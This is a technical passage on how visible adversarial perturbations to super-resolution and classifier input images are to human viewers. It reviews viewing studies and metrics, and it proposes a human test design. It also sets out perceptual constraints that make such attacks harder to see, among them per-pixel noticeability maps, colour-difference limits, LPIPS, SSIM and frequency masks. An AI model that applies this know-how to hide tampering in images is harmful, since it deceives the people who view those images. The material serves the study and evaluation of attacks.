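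Sensitivity to brightness drops again for very coarse patterns, but in *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024), a model that combines measurements from 18 studies, sensitivity to colour stays level. So a faint colour pattern that blends into grey at normal size can become a visible tint when the image is enlarged until a few pixels fill the screen. This fits the colour-difference figures for the magenta tint, which is conspicuous as a large area.

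The colour channels also contribute unequally to brightness. On a standard display, green supplies about 72% of the luminance of a grey, red 21% and blue 7%. Stripes of 8 levels in all three channels have a brightness contrast of 14%. The same stripes have a contrast of about 10% in green alone, 3% in red alone and 1% in blue alone, which is less than a 1-level change to all three channels would produce. All four 8-level patterns count the same under an L∞ limit.

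Attacks usually change the three colour channels separately, so the changes partly cancel in brightness. If their signs are independent, the brightness contrast is about three quarters that of grey noise, and the smallest visible noise at 60 pixels per degree rises from 1.6 to about 2.2 levels. The typical change in Choi and colleagues' attack on EDSR is also about 2.2 levels, so by Ahumada and Watson's formula it would be on the edge of visibility on a flat grey area at 60 pixels per degree. However, the real pattern may differ from noise with independent signs, and coloured speckle can also be visible as colour.

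### Screen and room

In dim light, contrast sensitivity grows with the square root of the luminance, and in brighter light it levels off. Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, tested backgrounds with luminances from 0.02 to 7,000 candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Sensitivity to light and dark patterns rose up to 200 cd/m² and then fell sharply, but sensitivity to colour did not fall significantly. Phones, laptops and monitors mostly show mid-grey below 200 cd/m², so raising the screen's brightness generally makes a perturbation easier to see, especially a fine one.

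The luminance of the picture itself matters in the same way. On a monitor whose white is 200 cd/m², mid-grey is about 44 cd/m² and a dark grey of level 40 is 3.4 cd/m². A change of one level is a contrast of 1.7% on the mid-grey and 5.5% on the dark grey, about three times as much. But by the square-root rule the eye could be up to 3.6 times less sensitive to contrast on the dark grey, which would roughly cancel the difference.

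Light from a window or lamp upsets this balance. If the screen reflects 2 cd/m² towards the viewer, the dark grey keeps 63% of its contrast and the mid-grey keeps 96%. A perturbation in a dark part of the image could therefore go unnoticed in a bright office but be easy to see in a dark room.

### Time and the way of comparing

In Ahumada and Watson's calculation, halving a brief viewing time raises the contrast needed to see a change by about 40%. Beyond a fraction of a second, extra time probably helps mainly by letting people look straight at more of the picture. The sliding-monitor experiment found that the resolution limit 10 degrees from the centre of gaze was 2.3 times lower than at the centre for black and white, and nearly 5 times lower for colour. A visitor scanning a page of previews sees most of them only out of the corner of the eye, but someone deciding whether to buy one looks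 straight at it. An image enlarged to 8 degrees across takes several glances to cover. Wuerger and colleagues let people look freely for as long as they liked.

How viewers compare the images matters at least as much. When two pictures are side by side, viewers have to look back and forth and remember one while looking at the other. Triantaphillidou and colleagues tried this on two monitors but preferred to alternate the pictures in one place, showing each for 3 seconds with a grey screen for 0.3 seconds in between. This reduced eye movement and fatigue, though viewers still had to rely on short-term memory.

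Without the grey gap, the comparison is a much stricter test, because changed pixels flicker while the rest stay still and the viewer doesn't have to remember the previous image. Flicker also makes coarse patterns easier to see. *Integration of spatio-temporal contrast sensitivity with a multi-slice channelized Hotelling observer* gives a version of Barten's formula for changing images. In this formula, nerve-cell inhibition cancels about 93% of the signal from a still pattern of 0.5 cycles per degree, but less as the pattern flickers faster.

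That 2013 paper is about the displays radiologists use to read stacks of breast scans, where the picture changes from slice to slice. Flicker would also reveal the overall brightening in the grey-sky example.

Vision studies often deliberately block the cue of change over time. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk did so by showing a burst of random noise before and after each pattern. The test for a perturbation should match the viewer. A website visitor has no clean copy, so showing the picture alone is the realistic test. Alternating directly between the clean and perturbed images suits a claim that nobody could find the change under any conditions.

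### Conditions that a claim should state

ModelFest's description of its methods fits on half a page. It gives a mean luminance of 30 cd/m², 120 pixels per degree, viewing with both eyes, half a second per pattern, and a threshold at 84% correct answers. A claim that a perturbed LR image looks unchanged needs similar details:

- the pixels per degree, or the pixel size and viewing distance from which a reader can work them out
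- the enlargement factor, and whether the software repeated pixels or interpolated
- the screen's white luminance, its gamma and the number of bits per colour
- the light in the room
- the time allowed, and whether viewers could move their eyes, lean in or zoom
- whether viewers saw the image alone, beside the clean one, or alternating with it, and with what gap
- the viewers' eyesight, including colour vision
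- how much of each picture is smooth, and how large the changes are there
- the detection rate that counts as "visible"

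## Testing whether people notice

Metrics and vision formulas only predict whether viewers will see a perturbation. Checking that prediction requires a test with people, and the result depends heavily on the question they are asked.

### Questions and their chance levels

| Question to the viewer | Score from guessing alone | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Are these two images the same or different? | Not fixed: how often viewers call identical pairs "different" | Detection |
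| Which of these two images differs from the original? | 50% | Detection |
| Which of these three images is the odd one out? | 33% | Detection |
| Did someone alter this picture? (no original shown) | Not fixed: how often viewers say "yes" to clean pictures | Detection without a clean copy |
| Increase the change until you notice it | None | Each viewer's own standard for "noticeable" |
| How visible is the change, from 1 to 5? | Not fixed: the score viewers give identical pairs | Strength of the change |
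| Which image has better quality? | 50% of the answers that pick an image | Preference |
| What does this picture show? | 10% with ten labels | Recognition |

A viewer who sees nothing will still be right some of the time. A simple correction removes the lucky guesses:

$$d = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

Here p is the observed score, g is the score from guessing, and d is the detection rate, the share of trials in which the viewer saw the change. A score of 75% on a two-choice question gives a detection rate of 50%. The formula assumes that people either see a change or guess blindly. This simplifies real vision, but it puts different question formats on one scale.

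Tests that ask viewers whether two images are the same or different need to include identical pairs, because viewers with equally good eyesight can get very different scores if some say "different" more readily.

Asking viewers about image quality does not test whether they notice a perturbation. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, distinguish image fidelity, which is how different a picture looks from its original, from image quality, which is how good it looks. If a perturbation made half of the pictures look crisper and the other half grainier, and viewers saw it every time, their preferences would still split evenly, as they would for two identical images.

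### The survey of 60 people

Huang and colleagues showed 60 people two sets of 10 image pairs. One set paired clean low-resolution images with attacked ones, and the other paired their super-resolution outputs. For each pair, people chose the image with higher quality or answered that they could not decide.

| Pairs | Could not decide | Preferred the attacked image | Preferred the clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
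| LR images | 44.49% | 28.99% | 26.52% |
| SR outputs | 3.51% | 12.16% | 84.33% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the attack is imperceptible in most cases. In the LR row, people had no consistent preference. Sixty people judging 10 pairs would give 600 answers, of which about 333 picked an image. The attacked image got 52.2% of those, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 58%. If people chose at random, a split at least this uneven would occur more than 40% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same people judged the same 10 pairs and their answers are not independent.

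The number of answers is uncertain. With 600 answers, every share would be a multiple of a sixth of a percentage point, and 26.52% is not. A total of 690 answers, split 307, 200 and 183, would reproduce all three LR percentages. The share for the attacked image would still be 52.2%, so the conclusion is the same with either total.

The even split is weak evidence of invisibility, because people can see a difference and still disagree about which image is better. Viewers can mistake fine noise for sharpness, which might explain the slight preference for the attacked images. More than half of the answers expressed a preference, although "could not decide" was available. Those viewers may have seen a difference, or they may have felt that they ought to choose. Pairs of identical images would have shown how often people state a preference when the images do not differ, but Huang and colleagues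 do not mention including any.

In the SR row, 12% of answers preferred the attacked outputs, even though heavy distortion covered them. People who click at random pick the attacked output about half the time, so up to a quarter of the answers may have been careless. Some viewers may also have misread the question or liked the patterns. Careless answers push any result towards an even split, which favours the attack in the LR part.

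Huang and colleagues do not state which model was attacked, the perturbation limit used in the survey, the display size, or whether viewers could zoom. They also do not report results for individual pairs, so an overall split near 50% could include one speckled picture that nearly everyone disliked, as long as preferences on the other nine leaned the other way.

### Asking what the picture shows

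Choi and colleagues tested observers on the SR output, not the LR image, for the altered score card and the closed eyes. With only 20 people in each test, the 95% interval for the share who were convinced runs from 83% to 100% for the score card and from 27% to 73% for the eyes. For the video frame, Choi and colleagues say only that the attacked LR image still looks more like the original than like the small version of the target frame, and a visibly speckled image could meet that standard.

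Sharif and colleagues tested visibility indirectly by asking 399 people, recruited online, to label 25 small pictures each, choosing from ten labels. Every picture appeared at its original size and enlarged two and four times. One group saw clean pictures, another saw attacks designed to look like the originals, and a third saw pictures within the same distance limit that were designed to mislead people too. If two groups label a picture and its altered version differently, the two versions cannot look alike.

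Under the L2 limit of 6, accuracy fell from 93% on clean pictures to 57% for the third group, a smaller drop than under the L∞ limit. For L0, one of the researchers edited 75 handwritten digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible. The edits changed about 4.5% of the pixels, and people read only 3% of the digits correctly, below the 10% expected from guessing, because the edits had turned the digits into other digits.

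Asking people to label images can show that a perturbation is too strong, but not that it is invisible. When an ordinary attack changed about 4.9% of the pixels, or roughly 38 out of 784, people still read 97% of the digits correctly, compared with 95% of the clean ones. A digit with 38 altered pixels can be readable and still look obviously tampered with. Similarly, viewers may recognise a frog in an LR preview that is covered in speckle. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a different test is needed to find out whether observers can tell altered images from unaltered ones.

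Recognition can also change in ways that a detection test would miss. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a random pattern to cut off further processing. People then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The attack used gradients from ten classifiers to push each picture towards the wrong label.

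Noise alone makes people less accurate, so Elsayed and colleagues included controls in their experiment. In one, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but broke its relation to the picture. In another, they gave people only wrong labels to choose from. For example, people saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog. The researchers found that the attacks influenced people's choices.

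Elsayed and colleagues found that the pattern of a perturbation can affect what people think they see. Their experiment does not show that an invisible change can do this, because they deliberately set the perturbation to 32 levels, large enough for people to notice on the screen, to improve the chance of an effect. Their viewers also had too little time to study the picture. A tester who cares about how viewers judge the LR image, and not only whether they suspect a change, should ask them what the picture shows as well as whether it has changed.

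### How small a change people notice

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had people set their own thresholds for noticing a perturbation. Each person started with a clean 299 × 299 pixel photograph and pressed a key to strengthen the perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. They could go back to the clean version at any time. The test used three photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat) and ten perturbations of each: eight artificial patterns and two attacks on a classifier. The artificial patterns moved the chosen pixel values towards mid-grey by equal amounts.

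Four extra trials checked whether participants were paying attention. In each, the picture stayed clean for 19 steps and became very noisy at step 20. Anyone who stopped outside steps 18 to 22 in any of these trials was excluded, which removed 26 of the 68 participants.

The table gives some of the median thresholds. The PSNR values follow from the size of the change and the number of values it affects.

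| Picture | Perturbation | Median threshold (levels) | PSNR at threshold (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Every value, towards mid-grey | 9.5 | 28.6 |
| Macaw | Every value, towards mid-grey | 8.5 | 29.5 |
| Cat | Central block of 101 × 101 pixels | 12 | 36.0 |
| Panda | One-step attack | 4 | 36.1 |
| Macaw | Multi-step attack | 2.0 (typical change) | 42.0 |
| Cat | 288 red values, scattered | 62 | 42.0 |
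| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 | 46.5 |
| Cat | Central block of 8 × 12 pixels | 35 | 46.9 |
| Panda | 96 whole pixels, scattered | 31 | 48.0 |

The visibility threshold ranges from under 29 dB to 48 dB, so no single PSNR separates visible changes from invisible ones. Position also affects visibility. With the same number of red values changed on the cat, people noticed the changes at 37 levels when they were around the eyes, but not until 62 levels when they were scattered.

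The rows for the two attacks are the most relevant to super-resolution, because these attacks spread noise over the whole picture. People noticed them at 36 and 42 dB, well above the 30 dB that attack papers treat as visually identical. The multi-step attack on the macaw became noticeable at a typical change of 2.0 levels, slightly less than the 2.2 levels by which Choi and colleagues' attack changed EDSR's input. A perturbation of that size may therefore be visible to about half of viewers like these. However, this comparison relies on one photograph and an attack on a classifier, and the viewers were expecting a change. The photographs were also about three times as wide as a typical LR image, and viewers didn't need to enlarge them.

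Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, asked a same-or-different question under stricter timing. People online saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other image for a second. Identical pairs were mixed in, and people called 4.1% of them different. The study covered seven kinds of attack on classifiers at three strengths each. These are the results for L∞ limits, with the correction for guessing applied:

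| Limit (levels) | Called "different" | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 3% |
| 4 | 11% | 7% |
| 8 | 39% | 36% |

At the usual limit of 8 levels, people noticed the change in more than a third of pairs, even with one short look and a gap that forced them to rely on memory. At 4 levels they rarely noticed it, although half of Sen and colleagues' participants had noticed the attack on the panda by that level. The test method probably explains much of the difference, since those participants could look back at the clean picture as often as they liked.

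These rates don't transfer directly to super-resolution. Laidlaw and colleagues computed the perturbations against classifiers trained to resist attacks, which can give them a different texture, and an attack on EDSR uses much less of its limit than many others. They collected 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, and five answers per pair are enough for a good average but too few to identify the pictures in which the change was obvious.

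### Which metrics agreed with people

Fezza and colleagues collected ratings under controlled laboratory conditions. They cropped 12 photographs to 299 × 299 pixels and applied six attacks at five strengths, producing 360 attacked pictures. Eighteen people with normal colour vision compared each one side by side with its original and rated the change from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying). They sat about seven picture heights from the screen and took breaks between the three sessions.

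The researchers then checked how closely each metric's ranking of the 360 pictures matched the ranking by average rating. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical.

If a metric matches human vision, every change that people find just noticeable should have the same score, whatever its pattern. In the published version of their study, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (2020), Sen and colleagues tested this by taking the median score at the threshold for each perturbation and dividing the largest median by the smallest. A perfect metric would give a ratio of 1.

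| Metric | Rank correlation (Fezza and colleagues) | Largest score ÷ smallest at threshold (Sen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MAD, a metric based on human vision | 0.973 | not tested |
| L2 (the same ranking as PSNR) | 0.958 | 90 to 143 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 11,786 to 56,933 |
| L0 | 0.915 | not given |
| L∞ | 0.645 | 14 |
| L3 (like L2, with cubes) | not tested | 11 to 18 |
| Distance between a classifier's features | not tested | 381 to 683 |

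L∞ is the worst metric in one study and among the best in the other because the studies tested different kinds of perturbation. Fezza and colleagues' perturbations all came from attacks that spread changes over the image, and they differed mainly in strength. A metric that measures total size ranks such pictures well, while L∞ ignores how many values changed. Sen and colleagues deliberately varied the pattern, down to a single red value in one pixel. About half of the participants never noticed that change, even at 128 levels, and for those who did, an average over the whole picture was close to zero, which makes the ratio for SSIM enormous. L∞ can't produce such extremes, because any visible change is between 1 and 255 levels.

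For a perturbation that covers the whole LR image, the ratings are the closer match, so PSNR is a reasonable way to rank such attacks by strength, though it is poor for comparing a full attack with one confined to a rectangle, or noise with a tint. A high correlation is also little evidence that a metric works near the borderline between visible and invisible, because Fezza and colleagues' strengths ranged from imperceptible to very annoying, and nearly any metric can separate those extremes.

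Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS, computed with AlexNet, and how often people said two pictures were different. Even a network with random weights did better than L2 distance. But they correlated averages over groups of pictures, one group for each attack and strength, so the result doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change in a single picture. Their two LPIPS-limited attacks both had a limit of 0.5, but people called 9% of the pairs from one attack different and 27% from the other.

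None of the metrics has a tested cut-off for LR images, and these studies used images that were three times as wide or, for Sharif and colleagues, a third as wide. Claiming that a perturbation is invisible in LR images therefore requires a viewing test at that size.

### A test for LR images

The most direct design shows the original in the centre of the screen with two copies beside it, one clean and one perturbed. The viewer clicks on the copy that differs from the original. Guessing is correct 50% of the time, and a viewer's caution or suspicion doesn't affect the score.

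1. Choose about 20 pictures before running the attack, and include several with large smooth areas such as sky, skin or painted walls. Picking the pictures afterwards makes it too easy to leave out the ones that look bad.
2. Check what the survey website does with the image files. Some websites convert uploads to JPEG, which would change the perturbation.
3. Show the pictures to one group at normal size and to another enlarged four times by repeating pixels. The groups must be separate, because someone who has seen the speckle enlarged knows what to look for. The report of the test should give the other viewing conditions as well.
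4. Randomise the side on which the perturbed copy appears and the order of the pictures. Show each viewer each picture only once.
5. Add four easy trials with noise of about 32 levels, and exclude anyone who misses one. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four.

The number of viewers needed depends on the detection rate the tester wants to rule out. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because a small study nearly always fails to find a difference. For example, if 13 of 20 viewers pick the right copy, the result is not significant, although 65% correct corresponds to a detection rate of 30%. The tester should instead show that the detection rate is below a stated threshold. The next table gives the number of answers needed per picture to do this with 95% confidence and about an 80% chance of success when the change is truly invisible.

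| Detection rate to rule out | Equivalent share of correct answers | Answers needed per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 30% | 65% | 70 |
| 20% | 60% | 160 |
| 10% | 55% | 630 |

A practical goal for most tests is to rule out that 20% of viewers notice the change. With 160 viewers, a picture passes if at most 85 choose correctly. If people fail the easy trials at the same rate as they failed Sen and colleagues' checks, the tester needs to recruit about 260 people per group to keep 160.

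Each picture needs its own result, because 19 clean images don't help an attacker who sends a speckled one. About one in five pictures with truly invisible changes will miss the cut-off by chance, so the tester should show any that fail to 160 new viewers. Retesting roughly doubles the risk that a visible change passes, from about 5% to 9%, so the report should mention every retest.

Each viewer's results matter too, because an average can hide a few sharp-eyed people. A viewer who guesses gets at least 16 of 20 pictures right about once in 170 attempts. One such score among 160 viewers is therefore expected by chance, but eight would mean that some people can see the perturbation.

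When viewers notice an attack, it helps to test them on two controls as well, random noise with the same input PSNR and the attack's own perturbation turned upside down, which Elsayed and colleagues used. If viewers spot the upside-down version more often than the original, the picture's texture is probably hiding the attack's changes. If they spot all three equally often, the perturbation is too large and the limit on its size has to be lowered.

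To choose a limit, the tester can repeat the experiment with perturbations of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, showing each viewer each picture at only one of these sizes. The share of correct answers should rise from about 50% towards 100%, and the size at which it crosses 75% is the just noticeable difference for that picture. Viewers still detect the change half the time there, so a limit for invisibility has to be lower.

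When viewers have no original for comparison, the tester shows them single pictures, half of them clean, and asks whether each one has been altered. No viewer should see both versions of a picture. The tester then compares how often people say "yes" to the perturbed versions and to the clean ones. This takes more viewers than a side-by-side test because both rates are uncertain. A perturbation that passes this test may still fail the side-by-side one, so a claim based on it should say that viewers had no clean copy.

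## Replacing the pixel limit with a perceptual one

An L∞ limit of 8 levels permits the same change in a clear sky as in a hedge, although the hedge hides it far better. A perceptual limit caps the estimated visible difference instead, and the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad V(x,\,x+\delta)\le\tau$$

Here V is a formula that estimates how different the clean and changed LR images look, and τ is the largest difference the tester allows.

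An attack can enforce an L∞ limit by clipping each value. Few other choices of V allow anything so simple, so the search usually subtracts a penalty from the damage whenever V passes τ:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2 - \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;V(x,\,x+\delta)-\tau\bigr)$$

If the weight λ is too small, the finished image exceeds the limit, and if it is too large, the search barely changes the clean image. Attack programs often adjust λ during the search.

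Most of the methods below come from research on classifiers. The formulas here replace the original classification loss with the distance between two SR outputs.

### A separate limit for each pixel

Fernandez and colleagues change photographs so that copy-detection software finds them more easily. Like an attack, this needs a hidden change computed from gradients. They start from a map of just noticeable differences, which gives an estimated threshold H for every pixel:

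$$L = \begin{cases}17\left(1-\sqrt{B/127}\right) & B<127\\[2pt] 3+3(B-127)/128 & B\ge127\end{cases} \qquad M = 0.115\cdot\frac{16\,C^{2.4}}{C^2+26^2}$$

$$H = L + M - 0.3\,\min(L,M)$$

B is the average brightness around the pixel, and C is the strength of the local gradient, measured with a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. L allows larger changes in dark areas and M allows larger changes in texture. The threshold is then multiplied by 0.24 for red, 0.12 for green and 0.63 for blue, because people see blue changes least. The changed image is

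$$x' = x + s\,H\odot\tanh(\delta)$$

where s sets the overall strength, 3 by default. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no value can pass its own limit, and the search needs no clipping.

For flat sky at level 180, H is 4.2, which gives limits of about 3 levels for red, 1.6 for green and 8 for blue. For foliage of the same brightness with a gradient of 100, the limits rise to 10, 5 and 26. A step of 25 levels produces a gradient of that size.

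The map would fit easily into the attack on super-resolution. In Choi and colleagues' update, ε sets both the step size and the final cap, so a tester would replace it in both places with each pixel's own limit.

Fernandez and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit on one photograph. With an L∞ limit of 4 levels, the change was visible in the sea and sky, and the PSNR was 36.4 dB. With the map, the change was much harder to see, although it reached 23 levels and the PSNR was lower, at 34.4 dB. The picture with the more visible change therefore had the higher PSNR. The researchers judged visibility themselves, on this one example, and ran no viewing test.

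The map measures gradients, so it treats an isolated edge as texture. This matters more in small images, because edges take up a larger share of an LR image than of the full-size photograph. A sky pixel beside a roof 60 levels darker gets limits of about 14 levels for red and 36 for blue, enough to draw a coloured fringe along the roofline. The formula also has no term for viewing distance or enlargement, so it allows the same change in a preview whether or not the customer zooms in.

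Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *AdvJND*, put thresholds of this kind inside an ordinary L∞ limit. If J is a pixel's threshold and J_max the largest in the picture, the change allowed is

$$k = \varepsilon\,(J/J_{\max})^2$$

and any k below ε/2 shrinks to a quarter. With an ε of 8, a pixel at 80% of the largest threshold can change by 5.1 levels. A pixel at half the largest threshold gets 2 levels, which then shrinks to 0.5, so saving the file may erase the change altogether.

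This method lowers the limit in smooth areas but never raises it in textured ones, so how much it weakens the attack depends on the picture. At an ε of 0.2, or 51 levels, the ordinary repeated attack cut a photograph classifier's accuracy to 1.3%, and the new version cut it to 2.4%. On small pictures of clothes against plain backgrounds, the figures were 5.7% and 16.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the lack of texture. They also judged that their photographs at an ε of 0.2 looked about as clean as those from ordinary attacks at 0.01.

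### Minimising colour difference

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Towards Large Yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations With Perceptual Color Distance*, dropped the limit on red, green and blue values. Their attack PerC-C&W extends an older one named after Carlini and Wagner, which minimises the perturbation's length plus a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. Colour difference takes the place of length:

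$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \Delta E_{00}(x,\,x+\delta)\rVert_2 + c\,g(x+\delta)$$

ΔE₀₀ is the CIE's 2000 colour-difference formula, computed at every pixel, g is the penalty, and c is the penalty's weight. A faster version, PerC-AL, alternates between steps that mislead the classifier and steps that reduce the colour difference. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), these perturbations can be larger in the usual norms and stay imperceptible, and they transfer better to other classifiers.

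The 2000 formula is complicated and non-convex, which makes the search harder, so *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses the 1976 straight-line distance instead. A tester who wants a fixed cap can start from the bands in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which treats differences below 1 as imperceptible, those from 1 to 2 as visible on close examination, and those from 2 to 10 as visible at a glance.

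Colour difference is a doubtful guide to how visible pixel-sized speckle is, because it doesn't account for how the changes are arranged. On mid-grey, raising all three channels by 8 levels gives a ΔE of 3.1 by the 1976 formula, while raising blue alone gives 4.6. The grey change therefore uses less of the limit, but people see fine detail far better in lightness than in blue. On greyish areas, the limit probably steers the attack towards the more visible pattern.

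Results on classifiers point to a similar problem. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) reported a smaller total colour difference for PerC-AL than for the Carlini-Wagner attack (91 against 153), but more than twice as much low-frequency distortion (1.59 against 0.67). Low frequencies are the coarse patterns, which people can see without zooming in.

### Bounding LPIPS

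Laidlaw and colleagues limit the distance between the features that a neural network computes from the two images:

$$d(x,x') = \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2 \le \tau$$

φ(x) is one long list holding the scaled features of every layer. They leave out the learned weights and take a square root, so their limit of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 on the more common squared scale. LPIPS limits from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

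Their first attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent, chooses each step by treating the network as linear near the current image. If g is the gradient of the loss and J the matrix that gives the change in each feature per unit change in each pixel value, the best step of LPIPS size η is

$$\delta^* = \eta\,\frac{(J^{\top}J)^{-1}g}{\lVert (J^{+})^{\top}g\rVert_2}$$

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. The step is long in directions that hardly affect the features and short in directions that affect them strongly. For a 120 × 80 image, JᵀJ has about 830 million entries, so the attack approximates the answer with an iterative method. It then pulls the image back inside the limit, again approximately.

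Their second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, uses the penalty formula from the start of this section and searches for a suitable λ. It was stronger than the first at a given visibility, and it would be easier to adapt to super-resolution because only the loss has to change.

LPIPS may be least reliable for small distortions, which are the ones a tester most needs it to measure. Fernandez and colleagues found that, at the distortion levels they worked with, it captured the effects of texture and brightness less well than hand-written models did.

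*Adversarial Purification and Fine-tuning for Robust UDC Image Restoration* (2024) used LPIPS to measure an attack's damage instead of its visibility. It attacked networks that clean up photographs taken by a camera behind a phone's screen. One network's outputs had an SSIM of 0.960 without an attack, 0.907 when the attack maximised squared error and 0.765 when it maximised LPIPS.

### Constraining SSIM

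SSIM fits the penalty formula with V = 1 − SSIM, and it has usable gradients. It also adapts to texture without a separate map. A window can keep a score of 0.98 with noise of a typical size up to 1.1 levels on flat sky, and up to 4.2 levels on foliage with a variance of 400.

The limit needs to apply to the worst windows, since a search that only has to meet an average can badly distort a few of them. It also needs a cap on brightness changes, because SSIM is barely sensitive to them. If an attack brightened the sky by 20 levels, a super-resolution model would probably reproduce the change, giving an output PSNR near 22 dB. The search would score that as heavy damage, although the model had correctly enlarged the image it was given.

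Attacks limited by SSIM alone seem to be rare. Sharif and colleagues came close by steering images towards high or low SSIM within an L∞ limit.

### Choosing the frequencies

Another option is to keep the L∞ limit but allow only patterns of a certain fineness. Choi and colleagues did this in their 2021 paper, using the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of patterns from coarse to fine:

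$$\hat{\delta} = \mathrm{IDCT}\bigl(m\odot \mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\bigr)$$

The mask m is 1 for the patterns to keep and 0 for the rest. In each round, the attack filters the perturbation, runs the model on the filtered version and takes a sign step as before. Filtering can push individual values past ε, so the finished image needs another check.

Their low-frequency attack kept the coarsest quarter of the patterns in each direction, and the high-frequency attack kept the finest quarter. In a 120 × 80 image, either one keeps 600 of the 9,600 patterns per channel. The high-frequency mask keeps only patterns that are fine in both directions, so it excludes plain vertical stripes and leaves patterns close to a checkerboard. At 60 pixels per degree, these have about 32 to 42 cycles per degree, which is near the limit of human vision. After fourfold enlargement they have 8 to 11, which people see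 easily.

The super-resolution networks were more vulnerable to the high-frequency attack. Choi and colleagues explain that these models infer hidden texture from fine patterns in the input and pass coarse ones through with little change. A low-frequency attack on EDSR therefore needed a large perturbation to degrade the output, and this visibly degraded the input too. For a deblurring network, the low-frequency attack worked better.

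*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* uses the same idea against classifiers. Its attack, SSAH, produced a low-frequency distortion of 0.06, about a tenth of the Carlini-Wagner attack's.

### AdvAD and very small perturbations

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, reduce the size of the perturbation itself. They borrow the arithmetic of diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, but use no generating network. The attack works like this:

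1. Mix the clean image with a fixed pattern of random noise.
2. Remove the noise in 1,000 steps. The noise is known, so these steps alone would return the original image.
3. At each step, run the classifier on the current estimate of the final image and use the gradient to shift the noise slightly.
4. Clip each shift so that the finished image stays within an L∞ limit.

The finished image is the original plus a weighted sum of the shifts. As the classifier loses confidence in the correct label, the shifts shrink towards zero, so the attack almost stops once it has succeeded.

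The table gives Li and colleagues' results against ResNet-50, a common classifier, on 224 × 224 images. PGD is an ordinary L∞ attack.

| Attack | Classifier fooled | Largest change (levels) | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.6% | 8 | 33.5 | 0.0517 |
| SSAH | 99.7% | 8 | 43.7 | 0.0021 |
| PerC-AL | 98.8% | 33 | 46.4 | 0.0029 |
| AdvAD | 99.7% | 2.6 | 51.8 | 0.0005 |

AdvAD's PSNR corresponds to a typical change of 0.65 levels per pixel value. An extreme version reaches 63.6 dB, but only if the classifier receives fractional pixel values, because rounding to 8 bits would erase most of the perturbation. The evidence that the perturbations are invisible consists of metrics and example pictures, with no tests with human viewers.

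Smaller perturbations also fool other models less often. AdvAD images made for ResNet-50 fooled a second classifier, MobileNetV2, 18% of the time, against 41% for PGD. With 10 steps instead of 1,000, AdvAD reached 44%, but its PSNR fell to 34.6 dB. PerC-AL had a different problem. It fooled two newer classifiers only 10% and 7% of the time, so a perceptual search can fail on an unfamiliar network.

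### Whether these methods suit super-resolution

Of these constraints, only the choice of frequencies appears to have a published test on super-resolution models. The three attack papers counted in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* used PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS to score their attacks. *RefSR-Adv*, from January 2026, still uses an L∞ limit.

Once an attack has changed a classifier's label, it can work on making the perturbation less visible. Super-resolution has no label to change, so some of the success against classifiers will not carry over. A tester could instead set a target, such as an output PSNR of 20 dB, and search for the least visible perturbation that reaches it.

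Even then, perturbations as small as AdvAD's may do only moderate damage. In Huang and colleagues' tests on LIIF at a scale factor of 4, a typical input change of 0.47 levels gave an output PSNR of 35.8 dB, or a typical output error of 4 levels. A typical input change of 0.89 levels gave 27.1 dB, or an error of 11 levels. AdvAD's change of 0.65 levels falls between these two input changes.

Moving the perturbation into texture is more promising because it need not reduce the total perturbation. In an LR image that is 60% sky and 40% foliage, cutting the sky's limit from 8 levels to 2 allows a limit of 12.4 levels in the foliage at the same minimum PSNR. How much damage remains depends on how much the model responds to changes in each area.

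The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues varied where the attack measures its loss. Their attack compares colours at sampled positions in the output, normally chosen at random. They also tried sampling only detailed regions or only smooth ones, with these results for LIIF on BSD100:

| Where the loss is measured | Input PSNR (dB) | Output PSNR, factor 4 (dB) | Typical output error (levels) |
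|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed regions | 38.44 | 18.96 | 29 |
| Smooth regions | 38.34 | 16.84 | 37 |
| Random positions | 38.34 | 16.70 | 37 |

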